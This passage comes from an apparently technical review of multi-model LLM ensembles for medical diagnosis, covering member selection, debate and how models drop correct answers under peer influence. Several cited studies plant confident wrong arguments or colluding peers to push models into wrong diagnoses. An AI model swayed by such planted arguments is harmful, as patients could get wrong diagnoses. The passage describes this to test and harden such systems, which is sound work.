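But the group did not lose more where a member was weaker. Qwen1.5 72B had its lowest score on the health questions, barely above the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten options, yet the group lost almost nothing there. On NEJMQA, the group did worse than the members' average, even though no member scored below 41 per cent.

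Peng and colleagues ran an even better test, using a group without any weak members. *Self-MoA* is a layered group that collects several answers from one good model instead of one answer from each of several models. It scored 46.2 per cent on NEJMQA, 48.0 on MedQA and 60.2 on the health questions, below the mixed group on all three. A weak member cannot explain Self-MoA's drop to 46 per cent on NEJMQA.

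One possible cause is the format of the answer. Besides accuracy, Peng and colleagues report precision, which here means how often the system is right when it picks a given option, averaged over the options. If a system names one option for each question, the two numbers are nearly equal. For GPT-5.1 on NEJMQA, they are 76.3 and 76.5. If many responses name no option, or name one in a form the scoring program can't recognize, accuracy drops but precision does not.

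| | Accuracy | Precision | Implied share without a usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJMQA, Llama 3 70B | 61.0 | 61.4 | 1% |
| NEJMQA, layered group | 47.3 | 57.9 | 18% |
| NEJMQA, Self-MoA | 46.2 | 54.8 | 16% |
| MedQA, Llama 3 70B | 71.4 | 71.5 | 0% |
| MedQA, layered group | 57.1 | 67.2 | 15% |
| MedQA, Self-MoA | 48.0 | 71.7 | 33% |
| Health, Llama 3 70B | 66.1 | 66.3 | 0% |
| Health, layered group | 65.3 | 67.0 | 2% |
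| Health, Self-MoA | 60.2 | 63.3 | 5% |

The last column is a rough estimate, calculated as one minus accuracy divided by precision. The groups scored much worse on the two exams where many answers seem to be missing, but not on the third. By precision, the layered group trails Llama 3 by about four points instead of 14 on NEJMQA and MedQA, and is slightly ahead on the health questions.

A strong preference for one letter can also push precision above accuracy, but then the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, normally falls below accuracy. This happened with Qwen1.5 72B on the health questions, where F1 was 13.2 and accuracy was 15.3. The layered group's F1 is above its accuracy on all three exams, so missing answers are the more likely explanation for its higher precision. Precision may somewhat overstate the group's performance if the missing answers are mostly to hard questions.

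Conflicting instructions are a plausible reason for the missing answers. An aggregator is told to synthesise several responses into a better one, and then receives the exam prompt. For NEJMQA, that prompt forbids explanations and requires a letter at the end, which conflicts with the instruction to synthesise. For the health questions, the prompt asks for the answer inside marked tags, which the aggregator may be less likely to omit.

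The variation in scores between runs also suggests a technical fault. If scores varied only because models choose words partly at random, the standard deviation on 655 questions could be at most about two points, but the layered group's was three times that. GPT-4 working alone had a standard deviation of 9.9 points on MedQA, where random word choice could explain at most 1.4.

These tables show that adding models can lower the score by 14 points compared with using the best model alone, but they are weak evidence that weak members caused the drop. The cause matters in a clinic because software can detect a missing diagnosis and ask again within seconds, while a wrong diagnosis looks just like a right one.

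Two other groups in the same study did beat their best members, both using the masking method, which leaves out the answers least similar to the rest (discussed in a later section). The group of six mid-sized open models mentioned above beat its best member by 4.6 points on NEJMQA and 1.2 on MedQA. A group of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 scored 79.6 per cent on NEJMQA, 3.3 points above GPT-5.1 alone, although GPT-4o-mini alone scored only 57.6. A group can therefore beat its best member even when another member scores almost 19 points lower, at least when something can filter out the weaker member's answers. Most of these gains are within two standard deviations of the runs, so I would not base a purchase decision on them.

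### Quality against diversity

Developers mix models hoping that one will have knowledge that another lacks. But every model weaker than the best one lowers the average quality of the responses the aggregator receives. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-MoA to test which effect is larger.

They began with the six large models from the table above and AlpacaEval 2.0, the preference test that Wang and colleagues had used. WizardLM, the best member, won 53.1 per cent of its comparisons alone. The mixed group won 59.1 per cent, and six answers from WizardLM, combined by the same aggregator, won 65.7 per cent. On medical exams, by contrast, the group of six did worse than its best member, perhaps partly because exam answers include a letter that can be lost when answers are combined, and AlpacaEval answers don't.

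Their second experiment is more useful for choosing members because its tasks have right answers. They used three small models with different strengths. Qwen2-7B was best at general exam questions (MMLU), a DeepSeek model at predicting what short programs do (CRUX), and Qwen2-Math at competition mathematics (MATH). They tested 13 mixtures of these models, each filling six places. Qwen2-7B was always the aggregator, except in the last row of this table.

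| | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model alone | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Second-best model alone | 60.9 | 36.3 | 53.8 |
| Range of the 13 mixtures | 65.4–68.9 | 37.0–47.0 | 61.2–67.6 |
| Best model six times | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |
| Best model six times, and as aggregator | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |

Eleven of the 13 mixtures beat the best model alone on general questions, where the second-best model was five points behind. None did on programs and mathematics, where the gap was 13 and 16 points respectively. Repeating the best model beat every mixture on all three tasks.

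A weak aggregator did surprisingly little harm. Qwen2-7B got 36.3 per cent of the program questions right alone, but 50.8 per cent after reading six answers from the DeepSeek model. The answers an aggregator reads seem to matter more than how well it could have answered alone.

Li and colleagues ran more than 200 experiments on this trade-off. They measured quality by the members' average accuracy, and diversity by the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of effectively different outputs in a set. Group accuracy rose with both but was more sensitive to quality, and the best results usually came from groups with high quality and relatively low diversity.

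The 13 published mixtures are enough for a rough version of this analysis. Fitting a straight line for each task, group accuracy $G$ against average member accuracy $\bar q$, gives

$$G \approx a + b\,\bar q, \qquad b = 0.40 \text{ (MMLU)},\; 0.45 \text{ (CRUX)},\; 0.43 \text{ (MATH)}$$

with correlations of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.84. So one extra point of average member accuracy goes with a little under half a point for the group. Replacing one of six members by a model 30 points weaker lowers the average by 5 points, and on these tasks that would cost the group about 2. This is a drag, though nothing like a 14-point collapse, which is another reason to suspect the format in the medical tables.

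The correlation is lowest for programs, where the exceptions show that a weak member can be a better choice than a stronger one if it is right about different things. Qwen2-Math was the weakest of the three at programs, with 27.9 per cent. Yet a mixture of three DeepSeek answers and three from Qwen2-Math scored 47.0 per cent, while three DeepSeek answers and three from the stronger Qwen2-7B scored 42.9. Replacing Qwen2-7B's answers with Qwen2-Math's also helped in the two other pairs of mixtures that allow the comparison, by 1.3 and 1.8 points. The aggregator was itself Qwen2-7B, so more answers from Qwen2-7B probably added little new information.

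Even so, none of those mixtures matched the DeepSeek model alone. Li and colleagues also built a combined task in which each of the three models was best at one part, which should be the most favourable case for mixing. Two mixtures beat Self-MoA on that task by 0.17 and 0.35 per cent.

The practical objection to Self-MoA is that it requires knowing the best model in advance, which is easy on a benchmark with an answer key but harder with new patients.

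### Mixing models from different companies

*Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for mixing models from different vendors in medicine. In its panel debate, three "doctors" take turns in a fixed order, each reading everything said so far and then giving a ranked list of diagnoses. A supervisor challenges them and writes the final list once the discussion settles, or after 13 turns at most. All the doctors get the same instructions, so only the choice of models differs between teams.

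Yuan and colleagues ran OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 between September and December 2025. Three sets of cases (MME, HMS and LIRICAL) cover rare diseases, and DiagnosisArena consists of difficult case reports from medical journals. The figures are the percentages of cases in which the right diagnosis came first on the list.

| | MME (40 cases) | HMS (88) | LIRICAL (370) | DiagnosisArena (165) |
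|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini alone | 10.0 | 43.2 | 28.6 | 32.1 |
| Gemini alone | 30.0 | 47.7 | 36.2 | 20.0 |
| Claude alone | 2.5 | 39.8 | 29.4 | 19.4 |
| Best team of three identical doctors | 35.0 | 47.7 | 33.8 | 35.8 |
| **Mixed team** | **40.0** | **51.1** | **35.7** | **36.4** |

The mixed team beat its best member on three of the four sets, by 4 of 40 cases, 3 of 88 and 7 of 165. On the fourth, LIRICAL, it trailed Gemini by about 2 of 370. Across all 663 cases, it made roughly 12 more correct first diagnoses than the best single model for each set. On DiagnosisArena, it beat the best team of identical doctors by one case. These margins are too small to support firm conclusions.

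A stronger argument for mixing is that the best member changes from one set of cases to the next. Gemini was the best single model on the rare diseases but 12 points behind o4-mini on the journal cases. A hospital that chose Gemini for its results on rare diseases and then used it on DiagnosisArena would have got 27 fewer first diagnoses right than with the mixed team. Mixing protects against picking the wrong model here, though the mixed team got two fewer cases right than Gemini on LIRICAL.

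Yuan and colleagues also conclude that a mixed team doesn't need uniformly strong members, because their mixed team did best on DiagnosisArena even though two of its three members were weak. I doubt this result is strong enough evidence, since o4-mini, the strongest model on that set, was also the supervisor and wrote the final list. Three Gemini doctors under the same supervisor scored 33.9 per cent, compared with 20.0 for Gemini alone, so the supervisor may have supplied much of the gain. They swapped the supervisor on MME, where the mixed team scored 40.0 per cent under Gemini and 42.5 under Claude. That is reassuring, but the test used 40 cases and has not been repeated on DiagnosisArena, where the team had weak members.

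In its third role, o4-mini decided whether each listed diagnosis matched the correct one. A second scoring method, which matches disease names by similarity of meaning and involves none of the three companies, gave much lower scores on two of the sets, but the mixed team still had the best score for first diagnoses on all three rare-disease sets. For lists of ten on HMS, however, a team of three o4-mini doctors outscored the mixed team with this method, by 75.9 to 72.4 per cent.

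Counting the cases the mixed team gains and loses shows more than comparing total accuracy. On MME, the mixed team's list of ten included the right disease in 22.5 per cent of cases where the best single model's list did not, and it lost none. On the other sets, the mixed team's list missed the right diagnosis in 6.8 to 14.1 per cent of cases when a baseline's list (from the best single model or the best identical team) included it. On HMS, the mixed team and the o4-mini team both reached 77.3 per cent because the gains and losses cancelled exactly. The two teams are not interchangeable, however, because they fail on different patients.

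#### Copies that talk and copies that do not

Li and colleagues found that repeating the best model works well, but Yuan and colleagues found that teams of identical doctors can do worse than one doctor. On HMS, the list of ten diseases included the right one in 70.5 per cent of cases when Gemini worked alone and 59.1 per cent when three Geminis discussed the case, a net loss of ten cases out of 88. The supervisor, o4-mini, was probably not the cause, since on its own it did better on that measure than either Gemini alone or the group.

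The two results are consistent if the discussion causes the harm. In Self-MoA, the copies answer independently and an aggregator reads all the answers once. In the panel, each copy reads the others' answers before it answers again, so the other copies can adopt an early mistake. A developer using copies of one model should therefore probably keep them from reading each other's answers. This is still a guess, because no experiment here compares the two arrangements on the same cases, and the models and tasks differ.

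### Different members can become alike

Choosing different members does not guarantee that they stay different once they start talking. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied groups that write code, screen job applicants and review scientific papers. Members give scores over several rounds, and between rounds they receive the others' comments or a summary of them. If $r_i^{(t)}$ is the score of member $i$ in round $t$, the group shows *conformity* when

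$$\operatorname{Var}\left(r_1^{(t+1)},\dots,r_n^{(t+1)}\right) < \operatorname{Var}\left(r_1^{(t)},\dots,r_n^{(t)}\right)$$

that is, when the scores move closer together. They also measured polarization, where the average score drifts towards an end of the scale, and inertia, where the average changes less and less from round to round. All three appeared in all three applications.

Conformity alone does not prove harm, because members also converge when they all find the right answer. It is more worrying that working in groups on code reduced the overall rate of security flaws but made particular kinds more common, apparently because the reviewers overlooked the same things. The clinical equivalent would be a group that is more accurate overall but reliably misses one disease.

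Ganesh and colleagues mixed models from different families, and the same problems remained. They conclude that different families often share blind spots. Some of their models, such as DeepSeek-V4, were more recent than those in the diagnosis study. But they tested whether mixing removes shared failures, not whether a mixed group diagnoses more patients correctly, and none of their tasks was medical. Both studies' findings can be true, because mixing may add some correct diagnoses while leaving the errors that all current models share.

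A diverse group therefore needs members whose results differ on actual cases, not just members from different companies.

### Selecting on size, time, variety and speed

Peng and colleagues offer a formal method for choosing members. They describe each candidate by four numbers:

- **Size** $z$, where smaller is better.
- **Inference time** $t$, the time the model needs to answer, where shorter is better.
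- **Diversity score** $d$, where higher is better.
- **Throughput** $r$, the amount of text the model produces per unit of time, where higher is better.

One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on all four and strictly better on at least one. In symbols, model $i$ dominates model $j$ if

$$z_i \le z_j,\quad t_i \le t_j,\quad d_i \ge d_j,\quad r_i \ge r_j$$

with at least one of these strict. The models that no other model dominates form the *Pareto front*. The idea comes from economics and is sensible in itself, since nobody should choose a model that is bigger, slower and less varied than another on the list. Peng and colleagues then sort the front by throughput and take the first six. If the front has fewer than six models, they fill the remaining places with the fastest of the rest.

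None of the four numbers measures whether a model answers medical questions correctly. The closest is the diversity score, which Peng and colleagues present as an aspect of performance. They have a model produce ten outputs and compare all 45 pairs. For each pair, they slide the shorter text along the longer one to find the best match, and count the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. If the best match has similarity $s$, on a scale up to 100, the pair's diversity is $100 - s$. The model's score is the average over all pairs.

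This score measures how much the wording varies among a model's own answers, but a group needs members whose mistakes differ from each other's. A model gets a high score if it guesses a different diagnosis each time, but also if it always reaches the right diagnosis through differently worded reasoning.

The rule also always puts the smallest candidate on the front, however poorly it scores, because a model can only be dominated by one that is no larger. Here the smallest is Medllama2, with 7 billion parameters, which the results tables call Medllama3. It scored 38.5 per cent on NEJMQA, the second-lowest of the 15, and was not among the six members chosen. The rule can exclude it only at the sorting step, if at least six other models on the front produced text faster. That would be a little surprising, since small models usually produce text faster than large ones, but Peng and colleagues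 do not report the memory sizes, times or throughputs needed to check this.

The six chosen models are Phi-4, the smaller and larger Qwen2.5, and the 32-billion-parameter models QwQ, OpenThinker and a version of DeepSeek-R1. They are all the candidates with 14 to 32 billion parameters; three smaller candidates and six larger ones were excluded. The much simpler rule of taking every model that fits on one ordinary high-end graphics card, except those too small to perform well, would have given the same list.

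The list is also less varied than it looks. Developers made QwQ, OpenThinker and this version of DeepSeek-R1 by training the larger Qwen2.5 further, so five of the six members belong to one family. Such a group risks correlated errors, which a score for wording cannot reveal.

The six selected members still did better than the older set of large models. Without masking, the layered group scored 66.0 per cent on NEJMQA with the new members, about the same as QwQ alone, and 54.4 per cent with the old set in the same experiment. The new members are mostly better models than the old ones, so this does not show that the Pareto rule was responsible for the gain.

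### A procedure for choosing members

The following order keeps accuracy first and leaves cost until the end. The thresholds are rules of thumb.

1. **Collect cases that resemble the intended use.** A few hundred recorded patients are a reasonable minimum, with the common diagnoses and the dangerous ones both represented. Split them into a selection half and a test half.

2. **Run every candidate alone on the selection half, at least three times.** Use the exact instructions and answer format of the final system. Record missing and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones, and repair the format before going on if they exceed one or two per cent. If scores jump by more than random wording can explain, find the fault first.

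3. **Name the best member.** Check whether it is best for each important diagnosis or only overall. If different models lead on different diseases, mixing has more to offer.

4. **Rank the others by what they add to the best member.** For each candidate, count the cases that it gets right and the best member gets wrong, and the cases where the opposite happens.

5. **Build three small systems with the same number of calls.** One is the best member repeated, with independent answers. One is the best member with the one or two candidates that add most. One adds discussion to that mixture. Try the best member as aggregator, but try another as well.

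6. **Run them on the test half beside the best member alone.** Count gained and lost cases, overall and for each dangerous diagnosis. Keep a group only if $g-l$ is at least about $2\sqrt{g+l}$ and a clinician who has read the lost cases finds them acceptable.

7. **Compare cost, delay and memory among the systems that passed.** The Pareto idea is useful here, provided that accuracy is one of the numbers.

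In step 4, the better second member is often not the second-best model. Suppose model A is right on 320 of 400 patients. Model B is right on 300, including 16 of the 80 that A gets wrong. Model C is right on only 280, but these include 36 of the 80.

| | Right where A is wrong | Wrong where A is right | At least one of the two right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 16 | 36 | 84% |
| A with C | 36 | 76 | 89% |

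C is weaker than B but offers more than twice as many corrections, along with about twice as many chances to spoil a right answer. Pairing A with C beats A alone only if the aggregator accepts C's corrections more than $76/36 \approx 2.1$ times as readily as C's mistakes. For B the required ratio is $36/16 \approx 2.3$. C is therefore the better partner, because it offers more corrections and requires a lower ratio, but neither model will help if the aggregator can't distinguish corrections from mistakes.

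The whole procedure has to be repeated when a company replaces one of the models. In the mixed-vendor study, the ranking of three leading models reversed between two sets of cases, and it could presumably reverse just as easily between two versions of a model.

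## Testing how easily members give up a correct answer

Even a carefully chosen group can lose a correct answer if the member that found it reads a weaker member's argument and adopts its conclusion. Testing each member alone cannot reveal this.

Suppose a strong member correctly diagnoses appendicitis in the man with abdominal pain. A weaker member writes that his white cell count is normal and argues at length for a stomach infection. The strong member then receives the case, its own earlier answer and this argument as one text, and generates a new answer from it. Nothing in the text shows that the argument came from a model that is often wrong, and a wrong argument can be as fluent as a right one. The instructions also encourage revision. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) told members to treat the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and asked for "an updated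 answer".

The same willingness to revise also lets a mistaken member accept a better argument, so a test has to count changes in both directions.

### The answer-change test

1. Ask each member every question alone, and save its answer and reasoning.
2. Ask it again, showing it only its own earlier answer.
3. Go back to the saved answer from step 1 and ask again in the same words, this time adding the other members' answers and reasoning.
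4. For steps 2 and 3, count the right answers that became wrong (losses, $L$) and the wrong answers that became right (gains, $G$).
5. Take a majority vote of the answers from each step.

Over $n$ answers, the peers' contribution to accuracy is

$$\frac{(G_{\text{peers}}-L_{\text{peers}})-(G_{\text{alone}}-L_{\text{alone}})}{n}$$

Step 2 matters because models change many answers when simply asked to reconsider. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 general exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o and retested the 5,200 answers to questions on which the copies disagreed. Asked to reconsider without seeing any peers' answers, GPT-4o changed 37 per cent of its own. It lost 452 of its 1,918 right answers and corrected 727 of its 3,282 wrong ones, so accuracy rose from 36.9 to 42.2 per cent. When it could see the peers' answers and reasoning, accuracy was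 45.9 per cent. The peers therefore contributed 3.7 points, but without step 2 the full nine-point gain would have appeared to come from them.

This effect varies greatly between models. On the same kind of question, with no peers involved, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 per cent of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 per cent. The wording of the instruction also matters. In a separate test on graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8 per cent of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7 per cent when told to reconsider.

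Good members rarely make the dangerous mistakes a developer most wants to test, so it helps to plant some. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), GPT-4o wrote a plausible clinician's opinion supporting each wrong option, to challenge a model that had first answered correctly. A developer should also show correct arguments to members that answered wrongly, and vary the speaking order. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which used general questions, groups adopted a misinformed member's answer in 0 to 17 per cent of cases when that member spoke first and 24 to 62 per cent when it spoke last.

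### Strong and weak members in one debate

Wynn and colleagues combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in groups of three, which debated for two rounds. They compared the majority vote before and after the debate on 100 random questions from each of three sets, and repeated the experiment five times. Alone, the models scored 82.6, 55.6 and 34.0 per cent on MMLU, a set of general exam questions, and 93.2, 76.4 and 34.2 per cent on school arithmetic.

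| Group | MMLU, vote | MMLU, after debate | Arithmetic, vote | Arithmetic, after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 81.4 | 82.2 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 82.6 | 81.0 | 93.6 | 94.6 |
| **2 GPT, 1 Mistral** | **82.8** | **80.8** | 93.4 | 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 65.0 | 68.0 | 88.4 | 92.8 |
| One of each | 57.8 | 63.4 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 65.8 | 58.8 | 90.2 | 87.8 |
| 3 Llama | 61.6 | 57.8 | 87.6 | 84.2 |
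| **2 Llama, 1 Mistral** | **51.8** | **43.6** | 82.6 | 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 40.0 | 28.0 | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| 3 Mistral | 33.6 | 24.4 | 43.6 | 46.4 |

With two GPT members and one Mistral, the plain vote on MMLU was as accurate as GPT alone, because the two GPT members could outvote Mistral whenever they agreed. The group lost two points of accuracy only after the members read one another's reasoning. This loss could be chance, since it amounts to about 10 answers out of 500 and the standard error of each score is nearly three points.

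The group of two Llamas and one Mistral gives clearer evidence. Before debating, its vote scored 3.8 points below Llama alone, and debating lowered its score by another 8.2 points. Mistral may not have caused all of that drop, since three Llamas with no weaker member also lost 3.8 points by debating.

Debate improved six of the 21 results for mixed groups, four of them in arithmetic. On MMLU, the two groups that gained each had one GPT member and at least one Llama, so the best member probably persuaded some of the others. Their final scores of 68.0 and 63.4 per cent were still far below that of GPT alone. The only mixed group to beat its best member by more than a point after debate was two GPT members and a Llama, in arithmetic. On the third set, which tests common sense, all ten groups lost 0.8 to 8.0 points of accuracy.

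If errors are independent and evenly spread, the earlier formula for weighting votes gives GPT's answer to a four-option MMLU question about six times the weight of Mistral's (2.66 against 0.44), so two Mistrals that agree should not outweigh one GPT. But the debate members are not given these weights, and the final majority vote counts all three answers equally.

Wynn and colleagues also found that members were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other member shared it. Telling members that they would score a point for each correct answer did not significantly reduce how often this happened, and in many cases increased it. But the study did not include a test in which members reconsidered alone, so it is unclear how many would have changed their answers without seeing a peer's.

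### Debate compared with asking again

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) included that control. Groups of ten copies of one small model answered difficult arithmetic problems (GSM-Hard) and difficult exam questions (MMLU-Hard) over three rounds. In the first condition, the copies debated. In the second, each copy revised its own answer in isolation. In the third, each copy read solutions to unrelated problems, which shows the effect of extra text regardless of its content. The first three columns below give the accuracy of the group vote, and the last two give the corruption and recovery rates during debate.

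| | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated text | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 6.9 | 18.8 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 12.9 | 18.9 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 14.8 | 17.7 |
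| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 21.4 | 15.8 |

Debate did worse than revising alone in all six comparisons, although the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also required the models to process two to three times as much text. Ministral's sharp drop in arithmetic is partly due to long prompts, since 17 of the 28 points separating debate from revising alone appeared when the model read solutions to unrelated problems.

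In three of the six rows, members corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they gave up right ones, yet debate still trailed. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to the vote discarding the improvements. The break-even condition described earlier is a simpler explanation for at least one row. If Ministral's members were right on 62 per cent of MMLU-Hard questions, as the group was, they would lose 9.2 percentage points by giving up right answers and gain only 6.7 by correcting wrong ones.

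With a stronger model, GPT-4o, debate made the individual copies more accurate but did not change the accuracy of their majority vote. Over all 4,900 questions that Hao and colleagues used, the five copies scored 77.35 per cent by majority vote after reconsidering alone, and exactly the same after reading one another's reasoning. The exchange corrected 107 majority answers and made 107 others wrong, and it required processing 57 per cent more text.

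### What makes an argument persuasive

A member might follow a peer's answer because of the answer itself or because of the reasoning behind it. To separate these two influences, Hao and colleagues gave models a correct earlier answer and one peer that supported a wrong one, and varied only what the peer wrote. The figures show the percentage of 500 cases in which each model switched to the wrong answer.

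| The peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| The answer with a claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| The answer with general text that solves nothing | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| The answer with a plausible wrong argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

All three models switched most often after a plausible argument about the question itself. General text persuaded GPT-4o but made DeepSeek more resistant, so length alone does not explain the switching. These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary debates, because the researchers deliberately chose questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. That choice may also make GPT-4o look worse than it is compared with the other two models.

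In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) examined when three small open models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B) change their answers. Three copies of a model debated questions on knowledge, moral judgment and safety. The researchers stopped a copy after it had read its peers' responses, before it wrote any reasoning, and forced it to choose an answer. Among the Qwen copies that went on to change their answer, 65 per cent of these forced choices already matched the new answer, compared with 22 per cent when a copy changed its answer without peers. The figures were 52 and 35 per cent for Llama, and 49 and 13 per cent for Gemma. When a member explains in writing why it changed its diagnosis, it may therefore often be justifying a choice it had already made after reading its peers' responses.

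They also measured how much a message shifted the odds from the reader's own answer to the peer's. For Qwen, a bare answer multiplied these odds by about 1.8, and the reasoning with the final answer line removed multiplied them by 3.7. Information about the source had effects of similar size:

- **Track record.** Describing the peer as having a strong rather than a poor record on similar questions multiplied the odds by 1.8 to 6.7, depending on the model.
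- **Status.** Calling the peer a professor rather than an ordinary member of the public made almost no difference to Qwen and Llama, and multiplied Gemma's odds by 2.2. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.
- **Authorship.** Labelling a text as the reader's own earlier answer, without changing a word of it, multiplied the odds in its favour by 2.1 to 3.7.

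Members of many clinical panels have titles such as "surgeon" or "radiologist", which are more like the status label than the track record. A developer who has measured each member's accuracy could put those figures in the prompt instead. Batra and colleagues used invented descriptions in their experiment and did not test whether giving measured accuracy improves group decisions.

After three rounds, debate beat the initial majority vote by about one point for Qwen and Gemma, and by an inconclusive half point for Llama. But it also raised the share of questions on which all three copies gave the same wrong answer, by 3.1 to 7.4 points compared with copies revising alone. On questions where the copies had first disagreed, three copies were worth barely more than one independent vote after twelve rounds of debate.

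### Against a wrong majority

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, replaced real peers with six simulated ones that gave only their answers. In the baseline, three peers chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then gave up 15.6 per cent of their right answers and corrected 32.7 per cent of their wrong ones. The share of right answers given up rose to 62.9 per cent when all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, while the share of wrong answers corrected rose only to 51.5 per cent when all six agreed on the right one.

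The paper's title depends partly on this baseline, in which the right answer already has the most votes. Peers already help mistaken models and protect correct ones, which leaves less room for further corrections than for further losses. The final levels, 62.9 and 51.5 per cent, are much closer together than the increases. The questions a model first gets wrong are also probably harder.

The differences between models are more useful to a developer. Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5 per cent of its right answers when faced with six wrong peers, and accepted 98.2 per cent of corrections from six right peers. Gemma 2 9B gave up 18.4 per cent of its right answers but accepted 5.0 per cent of corrections. Neither model was good at telling right peers from wrong ones, since Qwen followed nearly all of them and Gemma followed few. Counting only the right answers each model gave up would have made Gemma look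 like the better member, because that measure leaves out how rarely it accepted corrections.

GPT-4o did somewhat better in the tests by Hao and colleagues. Among answers that stayed the same when the question was simply asked again, and after adjustment for how many peers agreed with each copy of the model, it replaced a right answer with a peer's wrong one in 24 per cent of cases. When it was wrong and at least one peer was right, it switched to the right answer in 33 per cent. But about half of the copies with stable wrong answers had no correct peer. In a controlled version with four peers, GPT-4o was right in 14 per cent of cases when one peer was right, 61 per cent when two were, and 89 per cent when three were.

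The best results for debate come from logic puzzles. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, had groups work out which characters in a puzzle always lie, always tell the truth or may do either. The members discussed one character at a time, then voted. Groups completely solved 69 per cent of four-character puzzles, up from 17 per cent, and 36 per cent of eight-character puzzles, up from 3 per cent. Members can test any claim in such a puzzle against the rules, which may make good arguments easier to recognise. The procedure may also have contributed to the gain, because it made members reconsider every character in turn and let a supervising model such as GPT-5 settle ties. The study did not test members doing the same work alone.

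Even here, models that began in a wrong majority usually ended with the wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right answer in 34.4 per cent of these cases, GPT-5-mini in 30.0 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 3.6 per cent. A stronger model can therefore resist the group somewhat better. When they began in a correct majority, all the models ended with the right answer in over 97 per cent of cases.

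### The same test on medical questions

All the measurements above come from general questions or puzzles. The closest medical equivalent is *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, November 2026). Three copies of one model answered as different specialists, read a short report summarising all three analyses, and answered again. The questions came from MedQA and VM14K, a set of Vietnamese medical exam questions. The MedQA results show the percentage of times a member changed sides when the other two disagreed with it.

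| | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone member was right, and joined the majority | 71.9 | 61.6 | 59.1 |
| Lone member was wrong, and joined the majority | 76.4 | 68.4 | 77.7 |
| Accuracy of the vote before the exchange | 84.1 | 90.7 | 66.5 |
| Accuracy of the final answer | 83.3 | 90.7 | 67.1 |
| Accuracy of a vote over five independent answers | 86.3 | 91.7 | 71.5 |

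For the two larger models, a lone dissenting member gave up a right answer almost as readily as a wrong one. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes members of medical panels giving in to a wrong majority in the same way. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the majority was right often enough for the gains and losses to cancel out. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare these changes with those of members that answered again without the report, so some members may have switched only because their answers vary between attempts.

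They also tried a mixed group of all three models on 2,000 of the Vietnamese questions. The exchange mostly helped the weakest member, Llama 8B, whose accuracy rose from 47.5 to 63.1 per cent. Each of the larger models moved by less than one point, so the weak member did not substantially reduce their accuracy. The group's final accuracy was 69.7 per cent, only 0.9 points above Qwen's first answer and 2.2 below a vote over five independent answers from Qwen.

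Longer discussion may correct more errors. In *Collaborative intelligence in AI*, copies of one model discussed US medical licensing questions until they agreed. The initial majority was wrong on 19 questions. Discussion corrected 10 of those answers but changed two correct majority answers to wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues allowed only one exchange, through a report of three to five sentences. However, the two studies also used different models and questions, so comparing them does not show that length made the difference.

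Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Catching Agents*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite with peers set up to give wrong answers. On MedQA questions, a single peer with an arbitrary wrong answer persuaded the model in none of 20 cases. Two peers who agreed on a wrong answer persuaded it in 15 of 40, and in 12 of those 15 the model had answered correctly on its own. In a separate test on 100 cases, a confident wrong answer persuaded it 42 per cent of the time and a hedged one 14 per cent. An argument that cited details of the patient's case persuaded it about 12 percentage points more often than a generic one.

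The researchers also tested chest X-rays that the model had first read correctly. When two peers gave a wrong reading, the model adopted it for 90 per cent of 91 images. When the researchers instead added a harmless watermark to the images and included no peers, the model gave the same wrong reading for 43 per cent. Even in this medical test, almost half of the apparent persuasion did not depend on peers.

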